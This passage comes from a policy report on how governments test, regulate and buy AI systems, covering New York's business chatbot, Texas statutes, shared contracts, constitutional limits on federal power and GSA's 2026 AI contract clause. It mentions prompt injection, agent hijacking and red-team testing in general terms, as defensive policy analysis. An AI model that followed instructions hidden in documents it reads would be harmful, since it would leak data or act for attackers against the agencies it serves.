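A central tester such as GSA could not grade the chatbot's answer about cash without choosing a city, because the answer would have been correct in a place that allows cashless shops.

The wrong conclusion about tips was closer to a fault in the model, and a stronger model might have avoided it. A general reasoning test could have shown that such errors were possible, but not how often they would occur with these 2,000 pages and these users' questions. The refusals in 2025 depended on which subjects the city had allowed, and a test of the model alone does not include those restrictions.

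Even if OMB's rules for high-impact AI had applied to cities, they probably would not have caught the problem either, because the chatbot only gave information. A city that copied OMB's definition of high-impact AI could exempt a similar chatbot from testing.

### New York City's rules on AI

While the chatbot was in service, the city's AI rules mainly required agencies to report what they used. According to *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), an article in the New York politics magazine City & State, agencies have had to declare their algorithmic tools every year for six years. OTI publishes the list. Mayor Bill de Blasio, Adams's predecessor, had created the post of algorithms management and policy officer, but Adams abolished it in 2022, according to City & State (2023).

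In 2023 an audit by the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" in the city's use of AI between 2019 and 2022. His follow-up, which Smart Cities Dive dates to 27 August 2026, found that OTI had only partly implemented each of his three recommendations. It still had to develop requirements for approving AI tools, create procedures for data quality, monitor accuracy and bias, and define acceptable use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had no complete inventory, that some risk assessments were voluntary and that agencies reported their own tools. OTI replied that its March 2026 list contained a record number of tools, though a longer list doesn't show whether the tools work.

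In November 2025, the City Council unanimously passed a stronger set of laws called the GUARD Act, at least its third attempt in six years to regulate the city's AI (City & State, 2025). The package creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office must assess the risks of tools before deployment, take complaints from the public and carry out corrective action, according to *NYC Council Introduction 199*, intro.nyc's summary of one of the bills. A companion law requires citywide standards for fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation (New York City Council, 2025).

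These laws address the right stage, and they provide a power to take corrective action that neither comptroller has. Whether they would have stopped the chatbot depends on the standards. A wrong answer about cash is neither a privacy breach nor clearly unfair, so the office would have to explicitly include accuracy in its evaluations.

The office should have existed by June 2026. The city budgeted $1.4 million for six employees, but City & State found no sign of the office in July. City Hall later said that work was moving ahead but had announced nothing more by early September. Six people could not write test questions for every agency, but they could require each agency to write its own and check a sample of the results.

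### Limits of the case

In these reports, the chatbot gave wrong answers to honest questions, and nobody attacked it. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well it would have resisted prompt injection or protected private data. The question set described above would not show that either.

New York City is also an unusual local government. OTI used about 50 vendors on MyCity, two comptrollers audited the city's technology, and local reporters tested the chatbot. DiNapoli found in 2025 that New York State also lacked an effective framework for AI in its agencies, but that finding does not describe a typical county either. A town with two computer staff is more likely to buy a finished chatbot than to commission one. It may have no auditor or newsroom to notice mistakes, and it would struggle to write and grade a test like this one unless other governments shared theirs.

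## Texas's rules for state and local agencies, and the limits of federal power over them

A small town is unlikely to write its own rules for AI, but its state can write some for it. Counties and cities get their powers from the state, so a state legislature can give them duties that Congress often cannot. The Texas Legislature did so in 2025 with two statutes. *S.B. No. 1964* covers AI that state agencies and local governments buy or use, and took effect on 1 September 2025. *H.B. No. 149* deals mainly with companies, but since 1 January 2026 it has also banned some government uses of AI and required agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor of SB 1964 wanted an enforceable framework because existing laws did not adequately address transparency, accountability and individual rights.

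### Which systems face the stricter rules

The strictest parts of SB 1964 apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are specifically intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, decisions with a material effect on a person's access to a government service. An output is a controlling factor if it is the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning that officials act on it without meaningful human consideration, or if it can alter the outcome. OMB's rules for federal agencies left "principal basis" undefined, and Texas legislators added the second, wider test.

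Texas's rules further narrow the heightened scrutiny category by excluding any system whose purpose is to perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, prepare for an assessment, or detect patterns in past decisions.

Texas counties provide basic health care for some of their poorest residents. Suppose a county buys software that reads applications for this care, adds up the income on the pay slips and recommends approval or refusal. The recommendation can alter the outcome, so the software needs heightened scrutiny. If the vendor removes the recommendation and leaves only the income total, the county could call the software preparatory and therefore exempt. A misread pay slip would still lead a caseworker to turn away a patient who qualifies. New York's business chatbot would not have needed heightened scrutiny either, because it only gave information.

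### What state agencies and localities must do

Legislators left most of the detail to the Department of Information Resources (DIR), the state's technology agency. Localities have fewer duties than state agencies.

| Duty | State agencies | Counties, cities and school districts |
|---|---|---|
| List AI systems | All systems, with their purpose and risk measures | A review of heightened scrutiny systems only, which DIR sees on request |
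| Adopt DIR's code of ethics | Yes | Yes |
| Adopt DIR's minimum standards for heightened scrutiny systems | Yes | Yes |
| Assess each heightened scrutiny system for unlawful harm and limitations | Yes, by the agency or its vendor | No |
| Display a standard notice about public-facing or decisive AI | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Yes | Probably, but HB 149 puts this duty on a "governmental agency", a term it does not define |

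The code and the standards must follow NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This makes the voluntary guidance binding on Texas's public bodies, but there is still no passing score.

Under the minimum standards, a public body must document a heightened scrutiny system's known security risks, performance metrics and transparency measures before deploying it, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its intended use.

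SB 1964 makes state agencies' assessments confidential, so residents cannot obtain them, though DIR can request a copy. The federal rules allow agencies to keep assessments internal, but Texas exempts them outright from its public records law.

The two statutes also differ on disclosure. SB 1964 excuses a state agency from telling people that they are using AI if a reasonable person would know. HB 149 requires disclosure even when the use of AI is obvious, but allows the agency to put the notice behind a hyperlink. An agency that always discloses satisfies both disclosure rules.

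HB 149 bans governments from using AI to give people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment. It also restricts the use of biometric data or images gathered online to identify people without their consent, where the gathering would infringe their rights. Another provision bans deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. If the county's health software refuses older applicants more often because it misreads handwritten forms, the county has probably not broken this ban.

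HB 149 overrides any local ordinance, resolution or rule on the use of AI. A Texas city could not apply a version of New York's GUARD Act to private companies, and perhaps not even to its own departments, since the override has no exception for internal rules. But SB 1964 requires the same cities to adopt a code and standards, so legislators cannot have meant to void everything a council adopts on AI. A city that wants tougher testing would be safer requiring it in its contracts than in an ordinance.

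### Enforcement

The state attorney general enforces both statutes. Under SB 1964, agencies and vendors must report violations they know of, and the public can complain through a web page. The attorney general then decides whether to ask a court to stop the violation. Public bodies face no fines. The attorney general's office normally defends state agencies in court, so it would sometimes have to sue its own clients.

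The process is slower for vendors. The attorney general sends a notice, and the vendor has 30 days to fix the problem. If it does not, the state agency gives notice that it intends to void the contract, and the vendor has another 30 days before the agency may do so. The state comptroller may bar a vendor that has lost more than one contract in this way. A vendor whose software wrongly refuses patients thus has about two months before it loses a state contract on this ground. SB 1964 lets only state agencies void contracts, so a county has to rely on the cancellation terms in its own contract.

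Under HB 149, offenders have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not. Continuing violations carry daily penalties. Private citizens cannot sue. It is unclear whether the attorney general would collect a penalty from another public body.

State agencies, unlike counties, need not carry out a duty under HB 149 in any year for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated the money. An agency that uses this exemption must report it to the Legislative Budget Board with an estimate of the cost. Another provision may put more pressure on agencies by adding their use of AI to the criteria in the state's periodic reviews of whether an agency should continue to exist.

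### Testing without a duty to attack

Neither statute requires anyone to red-team a system. The duty in SB 1964 covers only "known" security risks, and a county that has never looked for weaknesses will know of few. Such a county could comply by copying the vendor's list of risks into a form.

HB 149 mentions red-teaming only as a defence. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers its violation through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing", or through certain other means such as outside feedback. This gives companies a reason to look for faults. But the defence does not expressly require companies to fix them, so a company that left a known fault in place could try to claim it, though a court might well refuse. The defence gives a county little reason to test, because a county faces little risk of a penalty.

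DIR could require more without going back to the legislature, because SB 1964 sets only the minimum content of its standards. It could also use its sandbox programme, which lets public bodies try out a vendor's AI system before deployment, with relief from some regulations. The vendor must first submit a risk assessment and a plan for dealing with harm found in the tests, and participants report performance to DIR every quarter. If DIR made an attack test a condition of entry, small governments would get one without having to arrange it themselves.

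Other states address AI security through purchasing paperwork. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has a section on AI-specific security and red-teaming, where the buyer records whether the vendor has tested for AI-specific attacks. A ticked box is weak evidence, but a buyer who has to fill in the form will at least notice if a vendor has done no testing.

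California's guidance on buying generative AI, issued in March 2024 under an executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom, tells state departments to identify a need, assess the risk and prepare to test before they buy. Vendors must disclose generative AI in what they sell, and departments consult the state's technology department about riskier purchases. The guidance does not bind counties and cities, and a governor can change it more easily than Texas can change a statute.

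### What Texas has done since 2025

DIR's board adopted the code of ethics and the minimum standards as state rules in February 2026. In May, Industry Insider's *DIR Advances Statewide Artificial Intelligence Governance Work* reported that DIR had added questions about AI and risk measures to its 2026 review of agencies' technology, and that every agency had taken part. It also reported that DIR had certified 57 of the 87 AI training courses submitted and turned down 21. Some state and local employees must take such a course every year.

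DIR had also published the standard notice, "AI System Facts", for agencies and localities to fill in and display. They do not send completed notices to DIR, so DIR cannot use them to count how many counties comply. A complete response to the survey is better evidence that agencies are counting their systems than that their safeguards work. DIR expected a final report in the autumn.

State agencies were due to adopt ethics policies by August. According to Treon, in *Texas Higher Education Board Adopts AI Code of Ethics*, the Higher Education Coordinating Board created a process for people to complain when its use of AI harms them. The board oversees higher education policy, but its code does not bind the universities.

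EdTX's *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026) lists what school districts should do to follow the rules. A district should appoint an AI risk officer to certify every risk assessment, set up a vetting procedure that its board has approved, and be able to disable any AI system immediately. The district can then stop a deployment itself, but it first has to notice that something is wrong, and in New York it took outside reporters to do that.

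Texas has moved its statewide cybersecurity staff from DIR to a new agency, Texas Cyber Command. DIR is still responsible for its own security and for vendors in its shared technology services. So the DIR officials who write the AI rules no longer work in the same agency as most of the state's security specialists, whose help they would need to turn "known security risks" into an attack test.

### Shared contracts and security reviews

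Small governments can get some expertise from each other. San José, California, had trouble getting information from vendors about privacy and data use, and found that other governments did too. About 50 agencies met in November 2023 to form the GovAI Coalition (City of San José, *Government AI Coalition*). By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*).

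The coalition's main tool is the AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe the technical details of their systems during a purchase. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), in an article with a co-author who worked for San José, judged the FactSheet and the coalition's standard contract clauses critical to reforming how governments buy AI. The coalition also offers a template incident response plan and, according to slides from the GovAI Coalition, a form for assessing an algorithm's impact. Agencies can look up other governments' AI contracts in Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* and sometimes "piggyback" on them, buying on terms another government has already negotiated.

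The fact sheet gives the Texas county questions that its two IT staff might not have thought to ask, and a vendor has more reason to answer a form that hundreds of customers use. But the vendor fills in the form, and nobody at the coalition tests the product. If the vendor writes that it has red-teamed the software, the county learns no more than New York's auditors did from a one-page summary.

Sharing contracts also spreads their omissions, so a county that copies a contract without a security clause will lack one too. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. Standard boilerplate made up 77 per cent, and transparency provisions such as audit rights made up 5.3 per cent. Cybersecurity provisions made up 3 per cent, or roughly 113 provisions, about one for every two contracts. These percentages are a poor measure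 of how strong the terms were, because a single good clause can be enough.

San José's council voted in April 2026 to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit, which will let it raise charitable money. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation is paying for the change, which should take about nine months, according to ArcaMax. Testing products for 900 agencies would cost far more than the grant. Board members will serve as individuals, so the board's decisions will not bind their cities.

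GovRAMP, a non-profit formerly called StateRAMP, lets governments share security reviews of cloud services. Independent assessors check each service against controls drawn from NIST's SP 800-53, and governments can consult the resulting list. Texas has a similar scheme for state agencies, TX-RAMP, which accepts GovRAMP's reviews. Like FedRAMP's, these reviews cover only the hosting service, so the county would still have to check whether the software reads pay slips correctly.

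### The decline of federal help

Local governments used to get a good deal of free security help from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warned them of threats and helped them respond to attacks. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit, runs MS-ISAC, and CISA paid for much of the work. CISA cut about $10 million of that funding in March 2025 and ended its agreement with the non-profit on 30 September. MS-ISAC now charges for membership.

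Counties losing the federal service could not use the 2025 round of the federal State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program to pay the fee. The round was worth about $92 million, but its terms barred recipients from spending the money on MS-ISAC services. Congress created the programme in 2021 with $1 billion over four years, and required states to pass at least 80 per cent of their money to local governments.

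The programme's legal authority also expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026, which is too short an extension to justify hiring a tester. In November the House also passed the PILLAR Act, which would renew the programme until 2033 and extend it to the security of AI systems.

CISA still scans localities' internet-facing systems for known flaws on request and has advisers around the country. These scans do not check whether an AI assistant follows instructions hidden in a pay slip. CISA also lost about a third of its staff in 2025, so a small county that wanted a penetration test of its AI would have to compete with the agency's other partners for the remaining specialists.

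### What Washington may order, pay for and override

Under the reasoning of *Printz v. United States* (1997), Congress could not order a county's IT staff to inspect AI products for a federal testing programme. In that case, two sheriffs challenged a federal law that made local police chiefs check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a federal system was ready. The Supreme Court ruled for the sheriffs by five votes to four, holding that Congress may not conscript state or local officers to administer a federal programme, however light the burden.

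*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended this rule to prohibitions. Congress had forbidden states to authorise sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The Court held that Congress cannot forbid a state legislature to pass a law, just as it cannot order it to pass one.

These rulings protect states as governments more than as users of technology. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), South Carolina challenged a federal law that limited how state motor departments could release drivers' personal data. Complying took state employees' time, but the Court unanimously upheld the law because it regulated states as owners of databases and also covered private resellers. A federal law that required every organisation to test AI before using it to grant or refuse a service could therefore probably bind the Texas county as well as a private hospital. A law that applied only to states and counties would be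 more doubtful, because the Court left open whether Congress may single them out.

Congress can also override, or preempt, some state laws. In *Murphy* the Court explained that a preempting law must regulate private parties, for example by giving companies a right to do business free of certain state rules. Congress could use this power against a state's rules for AI developers, but it would have more difficulty using it against SB 1964's instructions to Texas's own agencies, because those bind the state itself.

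State purchasing lies between these cases. Wisconsin once refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, and in 1986 the Court struck the policy down because it was in effect regulation. In 1993 the Court let a Massachusetts agency impose labour terms on the contractors cleaning up Boston Harbor, because the agency was acting like any other buyer. A county that refuses to buy an untested chatbot resembles the Boston agency, while one that boycotts a company because of chatbots it supplies elsewhere is closer to Wisconsin. Both rulings rested on what Congress had implied in its labour laws, so they do not settle whether Congress could expressly ban states from putting testing terms in their contracts.

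Congress has more power to influence states through grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The condition had to serve the general welfare, be clear in advance, relate to the purpose of the money, and neither require anything unconstitutional nor amount to coercion. In 2012 the Court found it coercive for Congress to threaten states that declined to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, with the loss of all their existing Medicaid funds. A condition that counties test AI systems they buy with a cybersecurity grant would easily meet these requirements. However, Congress has to authorise the condition, and an agency cannot attach whatever terms it likes to money that Congress has already provided.

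Even an uncertain threat to federal funds can influence a state. In June 2025 the Senate was considering a proposal to tie federal broadband money to a pause in state AI regulation. Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June. In the statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he told agencies to protect federal funding if federal law prohibited states from enforcing AI rules. Nine days after he signed the bill, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal.

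### The December 2025 order on state AI laws

Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on discretionary grants. An executive order cannot preempt state law, so Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would.

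He told them to leave some subjects out of that bill, including "state government procurement and use of AI". The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 kept this exception and gave law enforcement and public education as examples of services where states could set rules for their own use of AI. The recommendations have no legal force unless Congress enacts them.

The exception limits the bill Trump asked for, but not the lawsuits or grant conditions in the same order. The Commerce Department could therefore, in principle, list a law such as SB 1964 as onerous. This is unlikely, because the order mainly targets laws that make AI models alter truthful output or force companies to disclose or report information. HB 149 is at greater risk because it also regulates private developers. The June 2026 executive order includes provisions for states and localities, but it did not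 remove the constitutional limits on what the federal government can demand of them.

### Three ways to divide the work

Any national arrangement has to work for a place like the Texas county. Its two IT staff together work about 3,600 hours a year, mostly on passwords, broken equipment and backups. Suppose the county wants four AI systems and the staff can spare one hour in twenty, or 180 hours a year, for testing them.

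**Central model tests, local deployment tests.** A federal body such as NIST's testing centre would test the models, and each county would test its finished systems. This division suits what each group knows, because caseworkers know which applicants qualify for care and federal testers know how to attack a model. If the county needs 40 hours to test a new system and 10 hours to retest it after each of three yearly updates, four systems would take 280 hours in the first year, 100 more than the staff have. Two systems would take 140 hours, so the county could manage if it introduced AI more slowly. But the staff would still lack the skill to simulate an attack, and they would gain nothing from the federal tests unless the results, unlike GSA's, were open to counties.

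**Grants conditional on testing.** Congress would pay for security improvements on condition that recipients test their AI systems first. The condition would be lawful under *Dole*, but a small county might lose money by accepting. If an outside firm charged $12,000 to test each system, a county with four systems would pay $48,000, so it would do better to refuse a $30,000 grant and deploy the systems untested. A larger city would accept, so the condition would mostly improve security in places that already have plenty of staff. Congress could avoid this by paying for the tests separately, or by letting a state spend the money on testing for all its counties.

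Neighbouring counties would jointly employ one team of testers. Forty counties with four systems each would have 160 deployments, but many would buy the same products, perhaps 25 in all. The team would need 5,900 hours if it spent 80 hours on each product, 15 on each deployment and 20 on each of three yearly updates to every product. Four testers could do that. At $150,000 each, they would cost each county $15,000 a year, less than a third of the price of hiring a firm to test its four systems.

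The regional team suits the two-person county best because it supplies skill as well as time. Texas could build on its existing regional security centres at public universities, where students help monitor local governments' networks. The legislature could require counties to use the testers, which Congress could not directly order them to do, and a federal grant could pay part of the cost. County commissioners should still decide whether to deploy a system, but if they deploy it after an adverse finding, one of them should have to sign a published explanation.

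If counties rely on one team and it misses a fault in a popular product, forty of them may start using the faulty product in the same month. Each county could reduce this risk by having its caseworkers run a short test before launch and after every update, using, for example, fifty old applications with known outcomes. At two minutes an application, each test takes less than two hours, even in a county with two IT staff.

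## Contract terms as a security measure: the federal AI clause proposed in March 2026

OMB's memoranda bind agencies but not companies, so a federal agency that wants an AI vendor to do something usually has to write it into the contract. Suppose the Agriculture Department buys an assistant that answers farmers' questions about loans. The contract can require the vendor to report a break-in within three days. An audit right lets the department's testers attack the assistant and read its logs, which the vendor's ordinary terms might forbid. With an acceptance test, the department pays only if the product meets a standard, such as 480 correct answers out of 500 and no leak of another farmer's file in 200 hijacking attempts. If an update makes the assistant worse, the department can suspend it, or end the contract for cause and recover some of its costs.

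A vendor that lies risks much more under the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. Reckless disregard for the truth counts as knowledge. An employee who exposes the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. If the vendor certified that outsiders had red-teamed the assistant when nobody had, and the department lost its whole $2 million, the vendor could owe $6 million before penalties. But the false statement must have mattered to the payment. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that paying in full despite knowing of a breach is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that keeps paying for a chatbot after its own testers have warned against it therefore weakens any later case.

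### The two purchasing memoranda

OMB has told agencies what to ask of AI vendors in two memoranda. One of them, M-25-22, covers buying AI in general and was issued on 3 April 2025, the same day as OMB's rules on using AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), agencies should involve technical, legal and privacy staff in the purchase, and write terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy, testing and risk management. If a system will probably support a high-impact use, the agency should say so early and list in its call for bids the documents that vendors must supply. An agency that evaluates a product independently should use test data that the vendor cannot see and that resemble the data in real use.

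Whether OMB requires such testing is less clear. Hickok writes that M-25-22 requires independent evaluation, but GAO lists testing before the award among the steps that OMB only encourages. On GAO's reading, an agency may rely on the vendor's own figures when it buys.

OMB's memo M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, covers only large language models. Vendors must supply models that answer factual questions truthfully, admit uncertainty and remain "neutral, nonpartisan tools". As evidence, OMB wants a description of inappropriate uses, a way for users to report bad output, and a model, system or data card. These cards are short documents in which a developer describes training, known risks and test scores. OMB sets no minimum level of detail and accepts that few vendors produce all three kinds.

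Hickok's main criticism is that vendors evaluate their own products. Developers can train for popular benchmarks, and the model card may contain little information. Grok 4.1's card does not contain the word "bias", although the OMB memorandum is about bias. Users' complaints also go to the vendor, which decides whether to act on them. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has lobbied OMB for years for independent evaluation, but anyone can check these points against the documents. Hickok goes too far in suggesting that the government leaves the evaluation of language models to vendors, because GSA runs its own tests for USAi. GSA officials told GAO that they use those tests partly to judge whether a new version of a model justifies a much higher price.

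### GSA's draft of March 2026

GSA then tried to turn such advice into standard contract language. On 6 March 2026 it published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a nine-page draft clause it planned to add to its purchasing catalogue, the Multiple Award Schedule. The clause would make the contractor responsible for all its suppliers, including the developer of any model it licensed.

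Contractors would have to report any confirmed or suspected security incident to CISA and to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would send daily updates until they had resolved it and keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days. GSA took its definition of an incident from the federal information security statute, which covers threats to data and systems and breaches of security rules, so a chatbot giving a veteran the wrong deadline would not normally qualify. A separate requirement would give contractors seven days to report any change to the service that materially increased bias or weakened its safeguards. Both periods would start only when the vendor noticed the problem, so a vendor that monitored its product poorly would have less to report.

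**American AI systems.** Contractors could use only AI developed and produced in the United States. GSA extended the ban on foreign AI to components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. The security argument for the ban is that a foreign government might force a developer to hand over data or plant a flaw. But the ban was very broad. Most software contains open-source parts written all over the world, and a contractor might have broken the ban by using one AI library from a German university. A developer's nationality is also a poor guide to how well its AI resists attack, as the results for Gemini and Kimi in Gray Swan's contest showed.

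The government would own whatever its staff entered into an AI system and whatever the system produced. Vendors could not train models on this material, would have to log and justify any human access to it, and would have to delete it when the contract ended. They would license the system for "any lawful Government purpose". The system would not be allowed to refuse a request because of the vendor's discretionary policies, although GSA added that vendors would not have to retrain their models.

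**Testing.** GSA's proposed clause would let the government run automated tests of the system at any time, "as deployed and configured for government users", with its own questions. Vendors would have to provide the tools. An agency could therefore test the finished application, which is where New York's business chatbot went wrong. It could keep the questions secret from the vendor and suspend the system until the vendor fixed any fault. The clause would not require contractors to do any red-teaming themselves.

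Agencies would not have to use this right, and attempts to hijack an agent by hand may not count as an "automated" assessment. The penalty was also oddly narrow. A vendor would pay the costs of shutting down its system if the agency ended the contract over the rules on bias, but GSA wrote no equivalent for an agent that leaked tax records. In that case, the agency would have to rely on the rest of the contract.

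GSA's proposal let agencies and vendors renegotiate the terms on data and use in individual orders, but not those on incident reporting or the government's right to test, so a vendor could not have persuaded a hurried buyer to drop either.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and lawful use

While the rest of the draft added safeguards, its terms on use removed ones that vendors had chosen. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), a law firm's note, connects the draft with the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". In July 2025 the Pentagon had made agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic's terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company permit all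 lawful uses by a set deadline.

The Pentagon argued that Congress, the courts and military commanders decide what the armed forces may do, and that a supplier should have no veto. Officials said they had no plans for either disputed use. A commander who relies on Claude also needs to know that it will not stop working during an operation because of a company policy. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law had not kept up with software that can combine lawfully bought pieces of data into a profile of almost anyone.

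Anthropic refused to give way. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it heard the case. Neither ruling decided the merits. Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost a large customer, and other vendors could see what they might lose by refusing.

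The Pentagon's argument about democratic control is strong where the law is clear, because voters can remove a government but not a software company. It is weaker where Congress has not yet decided what the government may do with a new tool, because "any lawful purpose" then includes any use the law does not yet forbid.

Removing refusals also creates a security risk unrelated to weapons. A model receives an official's request and an attacker's hidden instruction as text in the same stream and often cannot tell them apart. If a vendor removes a refusal so that officials can produce sample phishing emails, an attacker who hijacks the agent may be able to produce them too. GSA's testers had reportedly warned of "unsafe compliance" in Grok. Agencies that need fewer refusals, for war-gaming for example, could buy a separate configuration for a named group of users and leave everyone else's safeguards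 in place.

### Objections, revisions and the clause in force

Contractors objected to the procedure as well as the content. Sheppard Mullin pointed out in *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) that GSA had used the comment process for routine schedule updates instead of formal rulemaking, which left little time to respond. GSA had planned to add the clause to the schedule in March or April but held it back after companies asked for more time, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Even the Foundation for American Innovation, a sympathetic think tank, warned in comments published as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that the clause would undermine its own objectives and Trump's wider AI policy.

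On 17 June GSA (2026) published a revised draft in the Federal Register and asked for comments. The draft dropped the ban on foreign components and would give vendors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before termination. It also pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains, and appears to have dropped the ban on refusals.

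The revised clause still drew objections from industry. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but said the duties GSA wanted contractors to pass down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it learns in training, so a contractor may have no contract with the developer in which to put the duties. PSC also asked for a phased start. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles".

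GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describe how much it had changed since March.

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All contracts for AI capabilities | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
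| Foreign AI | Complete ban, including components | Duty to maximise the use of US systems and to disclose changes made for foreign governments |
| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours of any confirmed or suspected incident | Report within 72 hours if government data may be affected |
| Accuracy and bias | Commercial efforts to follow the "Unbiased AI Principles", including political neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
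| Government tests | Automated, at any time | Automated, covering bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Vendor's liability for shutdown costs | Reasonable costs, for breaches of the rules on bias | No more than 25 per cent of the order |

The final version is more workable and gives agencies a stronger power to suspend AI systems. An agency no longer has to point to a performance problem first, so it could switch off a chatbot on the day of a worrying test result and investigate afterwards. Contractors must also provide a summary of the steps that an agent recorded, which would help an investigator trace a diverted payment. The softer wording on accuracy is harder to enforce, though, because a promise of "reasonable efforts" contains little that a court could find false. GSA does not ask for statements that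 would be much easier to check, such as one that two outside testers attacked a particular version for 40 hours in June.

Much of the remaining evidence comes from vendors. A contractor can use its subcontractors' own attestations to show that it has checked them, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that a contractor that builds on another developer's model may depend on that developer to tell it about incidents and changes. If the developer doesn't, the contractor has nothing to report but remains responsible to the government.

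The clause has applied to new GSA solicitations and the resulting contracts since 19 October 2026. Contracting officers can choose whether to add it to older contracts. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, an exception to its own purchasing regulation that stays in effect until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with public comments. In mid-November GSA still planned to add it to schedule contracts through an update called Refresh 34, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that commenters on the earlier drafts were partly relieved by the final version but still worried about how it would work in practice.

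### What GAO found in agencies' purchases

GAO's review shows why standard terms might help. Between October 2024 and April 2026, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense Department, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. GAO chose the 13 acquisitions for variety, so its findings do not show how common a problem is across the government. The contracts predate both OMB memoranda and GSA's clause, so the review does not test whether the memoranda or the clause work.

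Several officials had discovered too late that their contracts lacked terms they needed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities plan for disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so the agency used an existing one and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. The Pentagon's Maven programme, which looks for possible targets in imagery, started without clear requirements, and officials could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables. They later wrote performance measures into new contracts. They also gave several vendors small contracts to test their products, so the Pentagon had some evidence of its own before committing to larger purchases.

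Agencies also failed to record what they had learned. FEMA staff noticed that a model for assessing damage from aerial images struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of the advice, and FEMA then retained the vendor for another 12 months. By February 2026 it had retired both this system and the planning tool. Veterans Affairs dropped a system for detecting signs of suicide risk in survey answers because it was not enough of an improvement to justify the cost. The department recorded no lessons, although it was buying other tools for suicide prevention.

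GAO recommended that the four agencies collect such lessons and send them to a repository run by GSA, and all four agreed. The repository would spread good clauses, but agencies would still have to enforce them. Officials at every agency GAO interviewed said they lacked access to experts such as data scientists, and NIST officials said that no universal tests for AI exist. An agency that copies a right to test into its contract may never use it if it has no data scientist.

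GSA's final clause may not cover AI features that vendors add unasked. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer service chatbot that GSA had not requested. The clause does not apply when the language model is only incidental to the product, so a chatbot like this could easily fall outside it, even though the agency had written no terms for it.

### The reach of purchasing power

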